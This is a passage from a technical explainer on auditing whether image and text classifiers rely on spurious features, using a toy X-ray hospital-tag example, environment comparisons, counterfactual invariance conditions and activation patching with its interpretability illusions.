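The auditor still has to check the rest of the system, because the final decision could depend on the hospital field if another component uses it to fill in missing values, choose between two models or set the decision threshold. For images, developers can blank out the same area in training and in use. The guarantee then covers only that area, so a tag printed elsewhere would still reach the model.

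The guarantee doesn't extend to copies of the feature. If developers in the toy world delete only the tag and retrain, the new model may output the border, and on natural data it would give every patient the same answer as model T. Similarly, with real X-rays, Brown and colleagues' ordinary effusion models never received the patient's age, but a linear predictor could estimate it from their internal layers with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age. Brown and colleagues conclude that a model can learn a shortcut based on age or race without receiving either as an input.

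Removing all three carriers guarantees only that changing the tag, border or font won't change the prediction. It doesn't make predictions independent of the hospital. A model that outputs $c$ still agrees with the tag on 82% of inputs, because both follow the diagnosis.

Brown and colleagues note that removing information about a patient's group may also make a model less accurate, because some diseases are more common in certain groups, such as breast cancer in women.

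### What retraining costs

| Method | Models trained from scratch | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining test of one feature, five runs with it and five without | 10 | one edited copy of the data |
| ROAR, one attribution method on one dataset | 25 | scores for every image, five edited copies |
| ROAR, the whole 2018 study | 2,700 | 540 edited datasets |
| DiffROAR, one model and one share of pixels | 10 | scores for every image, two edited copies |
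| ROAD | none | scores and fills for the test images |
| KAFT-C | none | retraining of the final layer |
| ShorT, one condition | 125 | a linear age predictor for each model |
| Deploying a model without the field | 1 | a check of the whole system and a search for copies |

The number of runs needed depends on how much accuracy varies between them. If the standard deviation is 0.3 points, five runs of each kind give a 90% interval of about ±0.35 points around the difference. For that interval to fall within a margin of 0.5 points, the observed difference has to be below about 0.15 points. More runs don't make up for a small test set. One dataset used by Hooker and colleagues had only 2,443 test images, so an accuracy of 67% on it has a standard error of about 1 point.

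All these methods except ROAD also require training data, and most require the original training code, which outside auditors often don't have. Cai and colleagues note that repeating all of the training is infeasible when developers have adapted a large pretrained model. An auditor could instead remove the feature and repeat only the adaptation, but the pretrained model may already have learned to represent the feature.

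## Checking invariance when the data-generating conditions change

An auditor can also change which inputs the model receives, without retraining the model or swapping or covering the tag. Suppose hospital A's tag usually appears on X-rays with pneumonia in one dataset and on X-rays without pneumonia in another. A model that relies on the tag will make far more mistakes on one dataset than on the other. Each dataset is an environment, which means it was collected or built under one fixed relation between the feature and the label.

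The check has five steps.

1. Choose at least two relations, such as a tag that agrees with the diagnosis on 90% of images and one that agrees on 10%.
2. Collect or subsample labeled inputs that match each relation, using only inputs from outside the training data.
3. Keep everything else as similar as possible, including the share of each label.
4. Run the unchanged model on every environment.
5. Compare its accuracy across environments, and compare its predictions for each combination of label and feature value.

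The share of each label can affect accuracy by itself. If a model detects 95% of pneumonia cases and clears 85% of healthy patients, it is 90% accurate when half the patients are ill but 86% accurate when a tenth are. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reduces this problem by calculating accuracy for each label separately and averaging the results. It tests a language model on restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance go with lower ratings, the opposite of the pattern in the training data.

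Inspecting the predictions themselves can reveal an effect that a poorly chosen error measure misses. In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026), models that mark objects in images still drew a plausible outline when a correlation changed, but gave the object the wrong class, so a score for the outline alone would have changed little.

### The reversed tag

In the toy world, the tag agrees with the label on 90% of inputs. Suppose this rate changes, while the border and font still copy the tag and the core signal $c$ and context bit $k$ behave as before. The table gives each model's accuracy.

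| Model | Tag agrees on 90% | Tag agrees on 50% | Tag agrees on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| T | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| R | 90% | 89.2% | 88.4% |
| M | 90% | 50% | 10% |

Model R follows $c$ on 98% of inputs and is right on 90% of those, which adds 88.2 percentage points to its accuracy in every environment. The tag determines its output on the other 2%, which add 1.8 points at first and 0.2 points after the reversal.

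Model M never changed its answer when the auditor swapped only the tag, but it fails on the new data because the border and font, which are copies of the tag, change too. The auditor doesn't have to know that the border and font are copies, as long as they follow the tag in the new data. If the auditor instead builds the environment by printing new tags on old images, the borders and fonts don't change and model M remains 90% accurate.

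The size of the drop gives a minimum flip rate. Let $A(q)$ be the accuracy when the tag agrees with the label on a share $q$ of inputs, and let $\varphi$ be the share of predictions that would change if the tag and all its copies changed together. If the rest of the input has no connection with the tag once the label is fixed, then

$$\varphi\ge\frac{|A(q_1)-A(q_2)|}{|q_1-q_2|}.$$

This gives 0.8/0.8, or 100%, for models T and M, and 0.016/0.8, or 2%, for model R. Both figures equal the true flip rates.

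However, stable accuracy doesn't set an upper limit on the share of predictions that depend on the tag. Consider a variant of model R that outputs the tag on 2% of inputs, the opposite of the tag on another 2%, and $c$ on the rest. When the tag agrees with the label more or less often, this model gains as much accuracy on one group as it loses on the other. Its accuracy is therefore 88.4% in every environment, even though the tag decides 4% of its predictions.

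Detecting rare use this way also takes many labeled inputs. The auditor needs about 5,900 in each environment to have an 80% chance of detecting model R's 1.6-point drop at the 5% level. With swaps, 149 unlabeled pairs were enough for a 95% chance of at least one flip.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, built environments like these from Amazon reviews. In one task, the language model BERT had to predict whether readers found a review helpful, and the feature was the review's sentiment. They set separate vote thresholds for labeling positive and negative reviews "helpful", which let them change the correlation between sentiment and label without changing the texts. In the training data, sentiment and label agreed (positive and helpful, or negative and unhelpful) on 30% of reviews. As agreement in the test data rose, ordinary BERT's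 accuracy fell sharply, and at 80% agreement it did worse than chance.

### The definition of counterfactual invariance

Comparing environments tests averages, but an auditor may want to know whether each patient would have received the same prediction at the other hospital. Veitch and colleagues define this property formally. Let $Z$ be the feature and $X(z)$ the input that would have occurred if $Z$ had been $z$, with everything else left the same. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

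$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z,z',$$

except on a set of cases with probability zero. If $Z$ is the hospital, $X(z)$ includes the tag, border and font that the hospital would have produced. Model I is then invariant, and models T, R and M are not.

No dataset contains both $X(z)$ and $X(z')$, because each patient went to only one hospital. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived conditions that every invariant model must meet and that an auditor can check in ordinary data. The notation $f(X)\perp Z$ means the predictions have the same distribution for every value of the feature, and $f(X)\perp Z\mid Y$ means this holds among inputs with the same label $Y$.

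| How the data arise | Condition an invariant model meets |
|---|---|
| The label causes the input | $f(X)\perp Z\mid Y$ |
| The input causes the label; $Y$ and $Z$ may share a common cause, but the data are not a selected sample | $f(X)\perp Z$ |
| The input causes the label; the data may be a sample selected by $Y$ and $Z$, which have no common cause and only a purely spurious association | $f(X)\perp Z\mid Y$ |

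"Purely spurious" means that once we know the feature and the part of the input it doesn't affect, the rest of the input provides no further information about the label.

### Why the right condition depends on the causes

**When the label causes the input.** A viewer's opinion of a film shapes the text of the review, so the star rating is a cause of the text. Veitch and colleagues describe a model whose predicted rating changes with the film's genre, for example when "Adam Sandler" is replaced with "Hugh Grant". Suppose the data include only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do. Horror films in the data then have higher ratings, and even a model that ignores genre will predict higher ratings for them. The auditor should therefore compare genres only among reviews with the same true rating.

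X-rays have the same structure, because the disease causes what appears in the image. Model I outputs 1 on 82% of images with $t=1$ and on 18% of images with $t=0$, so it violates $f(X)\perp Z$ even though it ignores the tag. Among patients with the disease, it outputs 1 on 90% of images whether $t=1$ or $t=0$, as the correct condition requires.

**When the input causes the label and a common cause is present.** Readers decide from the text whether a review is helpful. Sentiment and helpfulness can still be correlated if, for instance, people review books more warmly and book buyers also click "helpful" more often. Here the auditor should not compare reviews with the same label. Suppose all book reviews are positive, all clothing reviews are negative, half of each are well written, and readers mark a review as helpful if it is well written or about a book. A model that looks only at the writing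 predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so it satisfies $f(X)\perp Z$. But among reviews that readers marked as helpful, it predicts "helpful" for all of the negative ones and only half of the positive ones. An auditor who compared only these reviews would wrongly conclude that the model uses sentiment.

**When the input causes the label and the data are a selected sample.** Now suppose helpfulness depends only on the writing, and sentiment is unrelated to both. A shop's archive keeps mostly helpful positive reviews and unhelpful negative ones. Positive reviews in the archive are therefore better written on average than negative ones, so a model that looks only at the writing will predict "helpful" for them more often. The difference disappears when comparing positive and negative reviews with the same label.

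An auditor who assumes the wrong causal structure can therefore fail a model that ignores the feature. Even with the right structure, the conditions assume that the feature is unrelated to the part of the input it doesn't affect, apart from the associations in the table. If hospital A's patients are older than hospital B's and the model uses age, its predictions may differ between the hospitals for patients with the same diagnosis, even though changing a patient's hospital would not change the prediction.

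Veitch and colleagues also tested whether training a model to meet the conditions makes it more invariant. They created an artificial feature by replacing common words such as "the" with marked versions, then trained BERT to predict a review's score with a penalty for violating one of the conditions. Changing the feature flipped as few as 1.4% of predictions when the penalty used the correct condition, and as few as 2.8% when it used the wrong one. Strong penalties based on the wrong condition also made the model much less accurate. In a second task, predicting whether a product was clothing, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to changes in sentiment. So the conditions can be useful for training, but in these experiments the researchers could also measure directly how often predictions flipped.

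### Independence without invariance

Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independence conditions limits how often individual predictions would change, so a model can meet all these conditions and still change its prediction for every individual.

Their example needs only two independent fair coins, the feature $Z$ and a second variable $U$. The output is $Z$ XOR $U$, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match.

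| $U$ | Output if $Z=0$ | Output if $Z=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

For either value of $Z$, the output is 1 half the time, so it is independent of $Z$. But changing $Z$ changes the output in both rows, so the flip rate is 100%. The earlier model that checks whether the tag matches the patient's sex works the same way.

Fawkes and Evans show that this is one end of a continuous range. With a two-valued feature and output, there are four kinds of individual: those whose output is always 0, those whose output is always 1, those whose output follows the feature, and those whose output is its opposite. Suppose each of the first two groups has a share $\lambda$ and each of the other two has a share $\tfrac12-\lambda$. The output is then 1 half the time for both values of the feature, whatever $\lambda$ is. The data look identical, but the flip rate is

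$$1-2\lambda,$$

which runs from 100% at $\lambda=0$ to zero at $\lambda=\tfrac12$. Only that last value gives an invariant model.

They also prove that, among discrete causal models that meet the independence conditions, the invariant ones have measure zero, roughly as a single point on a line has no length. This matters less for an audit because developers don't pick models at random from that space, and a model that never receives the feature or anything it affects is invariant by construction. An auditor who allows a margin also needs only a small flip rate, and the set of models with a small flip rate doesn't have measure zero.

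Exact invariance may be too strict a requirement. Fawkes and Evans prove that in almost all discrete causal models, an invariant predictor can use only variables that the feature doesn't affect. If a hospital's scanner slightly alters every pixel, the only exactly invariant model is almost always one that gives every image the same output.

Accuracy limits how many predictions can change when the tag is switched, which independence alone does not. Suppose a two-class model is 90% accurate for every combination of label and tag, and the rest of the input is unrelated to the tag once the label is fixed. Switching the tag can change a prediction only if the model is wrong under one of the two tags, so at most 10% + 10% = 20% of predictions can change. Lowering this limit to 1% would require 99.5% accuracy in every group.

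An auditor can also detect the XOR model's dependence on the feature by splitting the data by $U$, because the output always equals the feature where $U=0$. But the auditor has to know about $U$ and have recorded it.

*Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) describes recent work by researchers who agree with Fawkes and Evans that models can match on all observed data and still disagree about what would have happened to an individual. More data of the same kind therefore won't settle such questions. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that two additional environments can, but only if they satisfy an extra assumption.

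### Conditional-independence tests on a trained model

An auditor can test these conditions without changing any inputs by recording the feature, the label and the model's prediction for each test case. If the feature has two values, the auditor only needs to compare how often the model outputs 1 for each value, separately within each label. In the toy world, among healthy patients ($y=0$), model I outputs 1 on 10% of images with each tag, while model R outputs 1 on 11.8% of images with $t=1$ and 9.8% of those with $t=0$.

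Ravuru and Srivastava use a version of this comparison to decide which text features are worth editing. They take examples that contain a cue but whose true label isn't the one associated with it, such as a sentence with "never" that isn't a contradiction. They then test whether the classifier predicts the associated label more often on these examples than when the cue is absent. This takes little effort because it uses existing data, but like their test on edited pairs, it misses cues that make the classifier less likely to predict the associated label.

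Features with many values need more general tests. Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, applied three such tests to models that predict from drone photographs whether a cauliflower is ready to harvest. Using 194 images, they tested whether each of eight features was independent of the prediction given the true label. The features included the recording date, image brightness, plant position and head diameter.

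The base model's predictions depended on the date, brightness and head diameter. An adjusted version, which reverses predictions that seem unreliable, depended significantly only on brightness and head diameter. A network not trained on cauliflowers showed no significant dependence, which is a check that the tests don't flag every feature.

The adjusted model may still depend on the date. Its predicted readiness rose with the date, though less than the base model's, and 194 images may be too few for that trend to reach significance. Brightness also differed between recording dates, so the model could respond to the date through brightness.

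A significant result doesn't prove that the models use head size either. Leaves often hide the head, so the models may respond to other signs of maturity that accompany a larger head. Penzel and colleagues used three conditional-independence tests because, by a theorem they cite, no such test is reliable for every possible distribution.

### A study of models trained on a 98% correlation

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared methods for correcting biased image classifiers. Before applying any correction, they measured how the biased models behaved when the spurious correlation disappeared.

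For each of the four tasks in the table below, they trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on 800 images and used another 200 for validation. In both sets, an irrelevant feature agreed with the label on 98% of images. They scored the model separately on each of the four combinations of label and feature in the test set. In Camelyon17, the task was to detect breast cancer in tissue samples from two hospitals, whose images had a pink or a purple tint. The test set contained 1,700 images of each combination, so the hospital provided no information about the label.

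| Task | Feature tied to the label | Validation accuracy, same correlation | Average accuracy of the four test groups | Worst test group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | background brightness | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Smiling or not | opacity of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Blond or not | gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| Cancer in tissue | hospital | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |

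A model that used only the irrelevant feature would average 50% accuracy over the four groups, with 0% in two of them. Three of these models came close to that. The model for blond hair relied less on the irrelevant feature, perhaps because gender is harder to recognize than a watermark.

The validation column shows why an auditor can't rely on new data from the same source. A model that had learned almost nothing except the hospital was 99% accurate on images it hadn't trained on, because the hospital predicted the label in those images too. Collecting data from several sources doesn't solve this problem if the correlation is similar in all of them. If the tag agrees with the label on 90% of images in one environment and 85% in another, model T loses 5 points of accuracy and model R only 0.1.

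The auditor also cannot reuse the training images. Several of the models, including the one for cancer, were 100% accurate on every group in the training set because they had memorized the few images that broke the pattern.

Small groups also make accuracy estimates unreliable. With 200 validation images and a 98% correlation, each of the two rare combinations had only two images. The cancer model's scores imply that it misclassified both images in one rare group and no others, so an auditor would have calculated accuracies of 0% and 100% for the two groups. The 0% is compatible with a true accuracy of up to 78%, by the same calculation that gives the zero-flip bound. Even with 165 images, the accuracy for the worst group in the blond-hair test is uncertain by about 7 points either way.

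### When more than the feature changes

The tissue samples also illustrate the hardest part of the design, which is isolating a single feature. Delzer and Bender attribute the hospital effect to the tint, but the two hospitals' images may differ in other ways. Some images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and in the training data this bar appeared only with healthy tissue. The test therefore provides strong evidence that the model uses something that differs between the hospitals, but not that it uses color. That is enough for a claim about the hospital as a whole, but to test a claim about color, the auditor needs to recolor the images.

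The same uncertainty affects CounterAnimals, a well-known test of whether CLIP relies on backgrounds. It divides animal photographs into an "easy" set and a "hard" set, which is supposed to show animals against unusual backgrounds. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, found that CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set. By their estimate, errors due to the background rose only from 6.23% to 7.26%, about 1 point of the 14.5-point gap. They attribute many of the other errors to confusion between similar animals and note that the sets also differ in pose. The sets were bound to differ in accuracy because CLIP's own accuracy determined which images went into each set.

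However, their estimate of 1 point comes from an attribution method, so it may be too low. When Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to put objects from 33 classes in front of 20 kinds of background, CLIP's accuracy fell by about 24 points on average. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The editor may have altered the objects too, so the average drop could be too high. The two results suggest that CLIP's reliance on the background varies greatly between classes and that the easy and hard sets are a poor measure of it.

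Changing a sentence pattern causes similar difficulties in text. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models associate a subject area with a certain sequence of parts of speech. On a tweet sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.48 when the prompt used a pattern from another subject area. But the new pattern might also have made the instruction less clear, which would lower accuracy even if the model had learned no such association.

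A low starting accuracy can also hide an effect, as one result from Shaib and colleagues shows. Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 on the same task with both kinds of pattern, which could be mistaken for invariance. But when they replaced key words in the prompt with antonyms, the model still gave the original answer at a rate of 0.67 with the usual pattern and only 0.22 with the other. Stable accuracy is therefore informative only if the model does the task well to begin with.

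Artificial features give more control, but reversing their correlation with the label can also introduce unfamiliar values. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026), a study of the tabular model TabPFN, adds a random number to each record. In the training data, this number averages 1 for positive cases and 0 for negative ones. In the altered test data, the average for positive cases becomes −1. This reverses the correlation, but many of the new values are rare in training, so a model might change its answer because they are unfamiliar. Swapping the two original averages would reverse the correlation without introducing rare values. The study also records the share of predictions that stay the same when the number changes. This can reveal changes that don't affect accuracy because as many predictions become correct as become incorrect.

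### When to use environments instead of a swap

Comparing environments is most useful when nobody can make a credible edit. The cauliflower photographs have no date field to overwrite, and a picture of the same plant a week later would also show a week's growth. Veitch and colleagues make the same point about text, where it is difficult to change a document's sentiment automatically.

Real data from changed conditions is also the better choice when the auditor suspects copies but can't list them. Images from a hospital with a different mix of patients will contain that hospital's tag, border, font and anything else it adds, whereas a swap changes only the parts the auditor thought of.

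Some auditors receive only a log of past decisions and can't run the model. They can still compare predictions within each label, or reweight the log to imitate a different correlation between tag and label. If a model is right on a share $a$ of the cases where the tag agrees with the label and a share $b$ of the rest, its expected accuracy when they agree in a share $q$ of cases is $qa+(1-q)b$, provided that nothing else changes. For model R, $a$ is 90.2% and $b$ is 88.2%, which gives the 88.4% in the reversed environment. The log has to contain enough cases where the tag and label disagree. Detecting a 2-point difference between $a$ and $b$ requires about 2,200 such cases, or a log of about 22,000 cases at 90% agreement.

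If the auditor can run the model and edit the feature cleanly, swapping the feature's value is usually better than comparing environments, because it needs no labels, detects rare use of the feature with far fewer inputs, and shows how the output changes for each individual. Even a few dozen good edits are worth adding to a comparison of environments. For example, a single swap reveals that the XOR model uses the feature, which an independence test would miss at any sample size.

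## Tracing the feature's effect through internal units

A swap shows whether a feature changes the output, but not how. An auditor who can read and overwrite a model's internal activations can trace the effect through the model. A mediator is an internal unit or direction through which the feature may affect the output. Patching tests a mediator by replacing its activation with the one the model computes on another input.

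The idea comes from causal mediation analysis. Suppose a drug for a disease causes headaches, and the aspirin patients take for them also affects the disease. The drug then affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applied this reasoning to gender bias in language models, with neurons and attention heads (components that pass information from one word to another) in the role of the aspirin.

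### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let $x$ be the original input and $x'$ the same input with the feature swapped. Let $m(x)$ be the mediator's activation on $x$, and let $f(x;\,m\leftarrow a)$ be the output when the model runs on $x$ but the mediator has the value $a$. The total effect is the one that a swap measures:

$$\mathrm{TE}=f(x')-f(x).$$

The indirect effect is the change that passes through the mediator alone:

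$$\mathrm{IE}=f\big(x;\,m\leftarrow m(x')\big)-f(x).$$

The direct effect is the change that takes every other route:

$$\mathrm{DE}=f\big(x';\,m\leftarrow m(x)\big)-f(x).$$

"Direct" only means that the effect bypasses this mediator. It may still run through thousands of other units.

Patching measures the indirect effect in four steps.

1. Run the model on the original input and record the output.
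2. Run it on the swapped input and store the mediator's activation.
3. Run the original input again, but overwrite the mediator with the stored activation and let the model compute everything after it.
4. Subtract the output in step 1 from the output in step 3.

For the direct effect, the auditor does the reverse, running the swapped input with the mediator's activation from the original.

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. Suppose the output is $h_1h_2$ and both units copy the tag. Changing the tag from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1. If $h_1$ is the mediator, the direct and indirect effects are both zero, because the product stays at zero unless both units change.

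Vig and colleagues gave the language model GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that". The model assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" as the next word and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They measure the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, here about 93. The swap removes the occupation as well as changing the gender, so any patch based on it traces both changes.

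To study attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and replaced "she" with "he". In the small version of GPT-2, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as patching all of them. The sum of the heads' separate effects differed from their joint effect by at most 11.3%. The other 134 heads may still contribute, because many heads reduced the effect and the contributions of these 134 may largely cancel out.

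Researchers now often patch a direction, a weighted combination of many units, because a model can spread one concept over thousands of them. If $d$ is a direction of length 1, and $h$ and $h'$ are the activations on the original and swapped inputs, the patched activation is

$$h+\langle d,\,h'-h\rangle\,d .$$

This patch copies the component along $d$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the standard way to learn such a direction, trains $d$ until the patch changes the output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) write in *Whose Effect Is It?* that current benchmarks rank methods by how strongly or how often a patch produces the predicted output. Karvonen and Marks also edited directions in their hiring models, but without copying values from a second input.

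### What tracing adds to a swap

Suppose the output is $c+h_1-h_2$, where both units copy the tag $t$. Changing the tag from 0 to 1 leaves the output at $c$, so the total effect is zero. But patching $h_1$ alone from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, and patching $h_2$ alone in the same way lowers it by 1.

This model ignores the tag by any definition based on the output, but tracing shows that it does so only because two effects cancel. A later change to the model could end this cancellation. For example, if developers delete $h_2$ to shrink the network, the output becomes $c+t$.

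In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The model answers "Mary", and swapping the order of the names in the first sentence almost never changes that. An auditor might conclude that the model ignores the order.

Some attention heads signal which of the two names later heads should not attend to, and the later heads use this signal to find the right name. Makelov and colleagues ran the model on the sentence with the names in the other order, then copied the activations at the last word, from a layer between these two groups of heads, into the run on the original sentence. The signal no longer matched the sentence, and the model chose the wrong name in 54.8% of cases. The model therefore uses the order of the names internally. Its answer stays the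 same when the names are swapped in the input because the signal changes along with the sentence.

Tracing can also establish more than an unchanged output does. A complete layer is a set of activations through which all information from the input must pass, such as every position of one layer in a model whose later layers read only the layer before them. If a swap leaves every activation in a complete layer unchanged, it can't change the output for that input, or any other output computed from that layer, such as a second diagnosis or the output of a new final layer that developers train later.

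Internal units can change without changing the output, because later layers may discard the difference. In the model $c+h_1-h_2$, both units change with every swap while the output stays the same. A unit that copies the tag but has no outgoing connections would also change without affecting the output.

Tracing may help find rare uses of a feature, depending on how the network computes its output. Model R outputs the tag when $k=1$ and the core signal otherwise. Suppose its first layer computes $kt$ and $(1-k)c$. On the 98% of inputs with $k=0$, swapping the tag changes neither unit, so tracing reveals no more than the swap does. Now suppose the first layer keeps $t$, $c$ and $k$ in separate units and a later layer combines them. Swapping the tag then changes its unit on every input, so the auditor can see that the tag has entered the network. The auditor can set the unit for $k$ to 1, repeat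 the swap and see the output change. The auditor should then confirm the effect on a real X-ray with $k=1$.

### Dependence that patching misses

A version of model M, the majority-vote model, has one unit each for the tag, border and font. As with swaps, patching any one unit doesn't change the output, but patching any two flips it. Patching units one at a time therefore reveals no mediator, even though changing the hospital reverses every prediction.

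Testing groups of units solves this in principle, but the number of groups grows quickly with group size. GPT-2's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Vig and colleagues used a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the head that increases the joint effect most. In model M, this search has no basis for choosing its first unit. As with carriers, the auditor can instead patch all the units together and then leave some out.

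Ablation, which removes a unit's contribution, for example by setting it to zero, can also miss a model's use of a feature because other units may take over. Suppose one unit carries the tag to the output, and a backup unit stays at zero unless the first is ablated. Ablating the first unit then does not change the output, even though the intact model relied on that unit. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Tom McGrath and others demonstrated this in large language models. When they ablated one component, later components that are normally inactive became active, so researchers testing whole components could wrongly conclude that the ablated one had no role.

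The auditor can reduce this problem by freezing later units at their values from the unaltered run. In the example, freezing the backup at zero would reveal the first unit's contribution. Tanyel and Ayvaz use freezing to separate routes, though not to look for backups. They freeze the attention weights (which determine how much each word draws on the others) in every later layer and measure how much of a patch's effect disappears.

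A search also misses mediators outside the units it tests. Vig and colleagues patched neurons only at the word for the profession, so their neuron results leave out whatever the model computed at later words. Tanyel and Ayvaz give the example of a film review in which the adjective and the verb both express the reviewer's opinion. At an early layer of the model Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching either word alone moved the answer only about half as far as patching the whole layer, so an auditor who patched only the adjective would miss about half of the effect.

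It therefore makes sense to compare the joint effect of all the mediators found with the total effect. A gap means that something is missing or that mediators interact. But the list may be incomplete even if there is no gap, because the effects of unknown mediators can cancel out. If the known mediators carry the whole effect of 1, two unknown ones could still carry +1 and −1. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar distinction about circuits, the sets of components that researchers identify as responsible for a behavior. If ablating a circuit changes the behavior, this establishes the effect of that ablation on the tested prompts, but not that the behavior arises only in that circuit.

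Patching a complete layer avoids both omissions. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that this gives exactly the total effect if the two inputs have the same length and their positions line up. But because the result always equals that of swapping the feature in the input, it contains no information about the route the effect takes through the model.

### How a learned direction can create an effect

Patching a learned direction can produce an effect that the feature doesn't have in the model. Suppose a layer has two units. The tag changes only the first, and the output depends only on the second, so the tag has no effect. If the tag changes the first unit by 1, patching along the diagonal $d=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ adds ½ to each unit, which raises the output by ½. Patching along the other diagonal, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, lowers the output by ½. The two effects add up to zero, which is also the effect of copying both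 units, but a search for a direction with a large effect will return only one of them.

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The direction combines a disconnected part, which varies with the feature but doesn't influence the output, with a dormant part, which could influence the output but doesn't vary with the feature. They found a real case in GPT-2 using the sentences about Mary and John. They used DAS to learn one direction in an MLP layer (a block of neurons) that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. They learned another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

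| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations at the last word | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Copying all of the MLP layer's activations slightly helped the model, yet copying only one learned direction removed almost half of its preference. Most of this effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output. The layer maps 3,072 neurons to 768 output numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the output. In the residual stream, most of the effect remained after the same removal, and they consider that direction faithful.

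They acknowledge that the result in the MLP layer could also mean that the layer contains two real mediators that normally cancel, as in the model $c+h_1-h_2$. They think this is unlikely, because their argument implies that a direction of this kind exists in nearly every MLP layer between two components that exchange information. So many exact cancellations would be hard to explain.

Zhengxuan Wu and others published a reply in 2024. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its main objection, which is that a representation the model uses can overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so the overlap alone doesn't make a finding an illusion. For example, suppose a layer has two units that both copy the tag, and the output depends only on the second. Changing the tag moves the activations along the diagonal, and the output ignores the first unit's part of that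 change. Patching along the diagonal still has the same effect as swapping the tag, because the tag reaches the output through the second unit.

The objection is correct about overlap, but the check in the last row of the table doesn't rely on overlap alone. In this small example, removing the ignored part leaves the second unit, and patching that unit still has the full effect, whereas in the illusion the effect disappears. So the check is useful even if one accepts the reply, although real cases can fall between these two outcomes, as the MLP layer does with 13.5% remaining.

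### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing every learned direction with a simpler reference, copying all the activations at the same place. This involves no training, so its effect can't be an artifact of training. They prove that when the change in activations is small, the effects of patching perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching all the activations. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the full patch only if the other directions together move the output the opposite way.

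Changing a learned direction often has a much larger effect than a full swap. In the last activations before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction learned with DAS moved the answer about three times as far as swapping the entire film review. Across six small models, the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. DAS also yielded effects at places inside the networks where copying all the activations had no significant effect.

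The training objective explains most of this excess effect. The usual version of DAS keeps training the direction to make the predicted answer more likely, even after its effect exceeds that of the real input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the observed effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. An auditor should therefore first measure the effect of copying everything, then train toward that value and treat any effect above it as a product of the method.

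This comparison can't detect every illusion. Makelov and colleagues describe a toy network that computes three hidden units, $(x,0,x)$, from an input $x$ and outputs $2h_2+h_3$, which equals $x$. Patching along the diagonal between the first two units changes the output from $x$ to $x'$, just as copying all three units does, so the comparison shows no excess effect. But the first unit doesn't affect the output, and the second is zero on every real input. Removing the first unit from the direction and patching only the second has no effect, which reveals the illusion.

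### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues describe a broader kind of false alarm. They imagine taking a language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural, and adding a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. The new model gives the same output as the old one on every input. But a learned direction halfway between the inert neuron and the direction that controls verb number links the two. Copying the value along this learned direction from a sentence about a woman to one about a man can change "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose the verb. They call such a link a parasite feature.

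Both parts of a parasite feature may be in normal use, unlike in Makelov and colleagues' illusion. A real model uses gender to choose between "he" and "she", and it uses the verb direction for ordinary sentences. The learned map adds the link between the two, so removing only disconnected parts may not expose the parasite.

Learned maps differ in how easily they can create such links. With any invertible linear map, the patched activation is

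$$h+\langle r,\,h'-h\rangle\,w,\qquad \langle r,w\rangle=1 .$$

The patch reads the difference between two inputs along $r$ and writes it along $w$. DAS normally uses a rotation, which forces $r$ and $w$ to be the same direction. A general linear map lets them differ, so the patch can read a weak signal along $r$ and write an amplified version along $w$.

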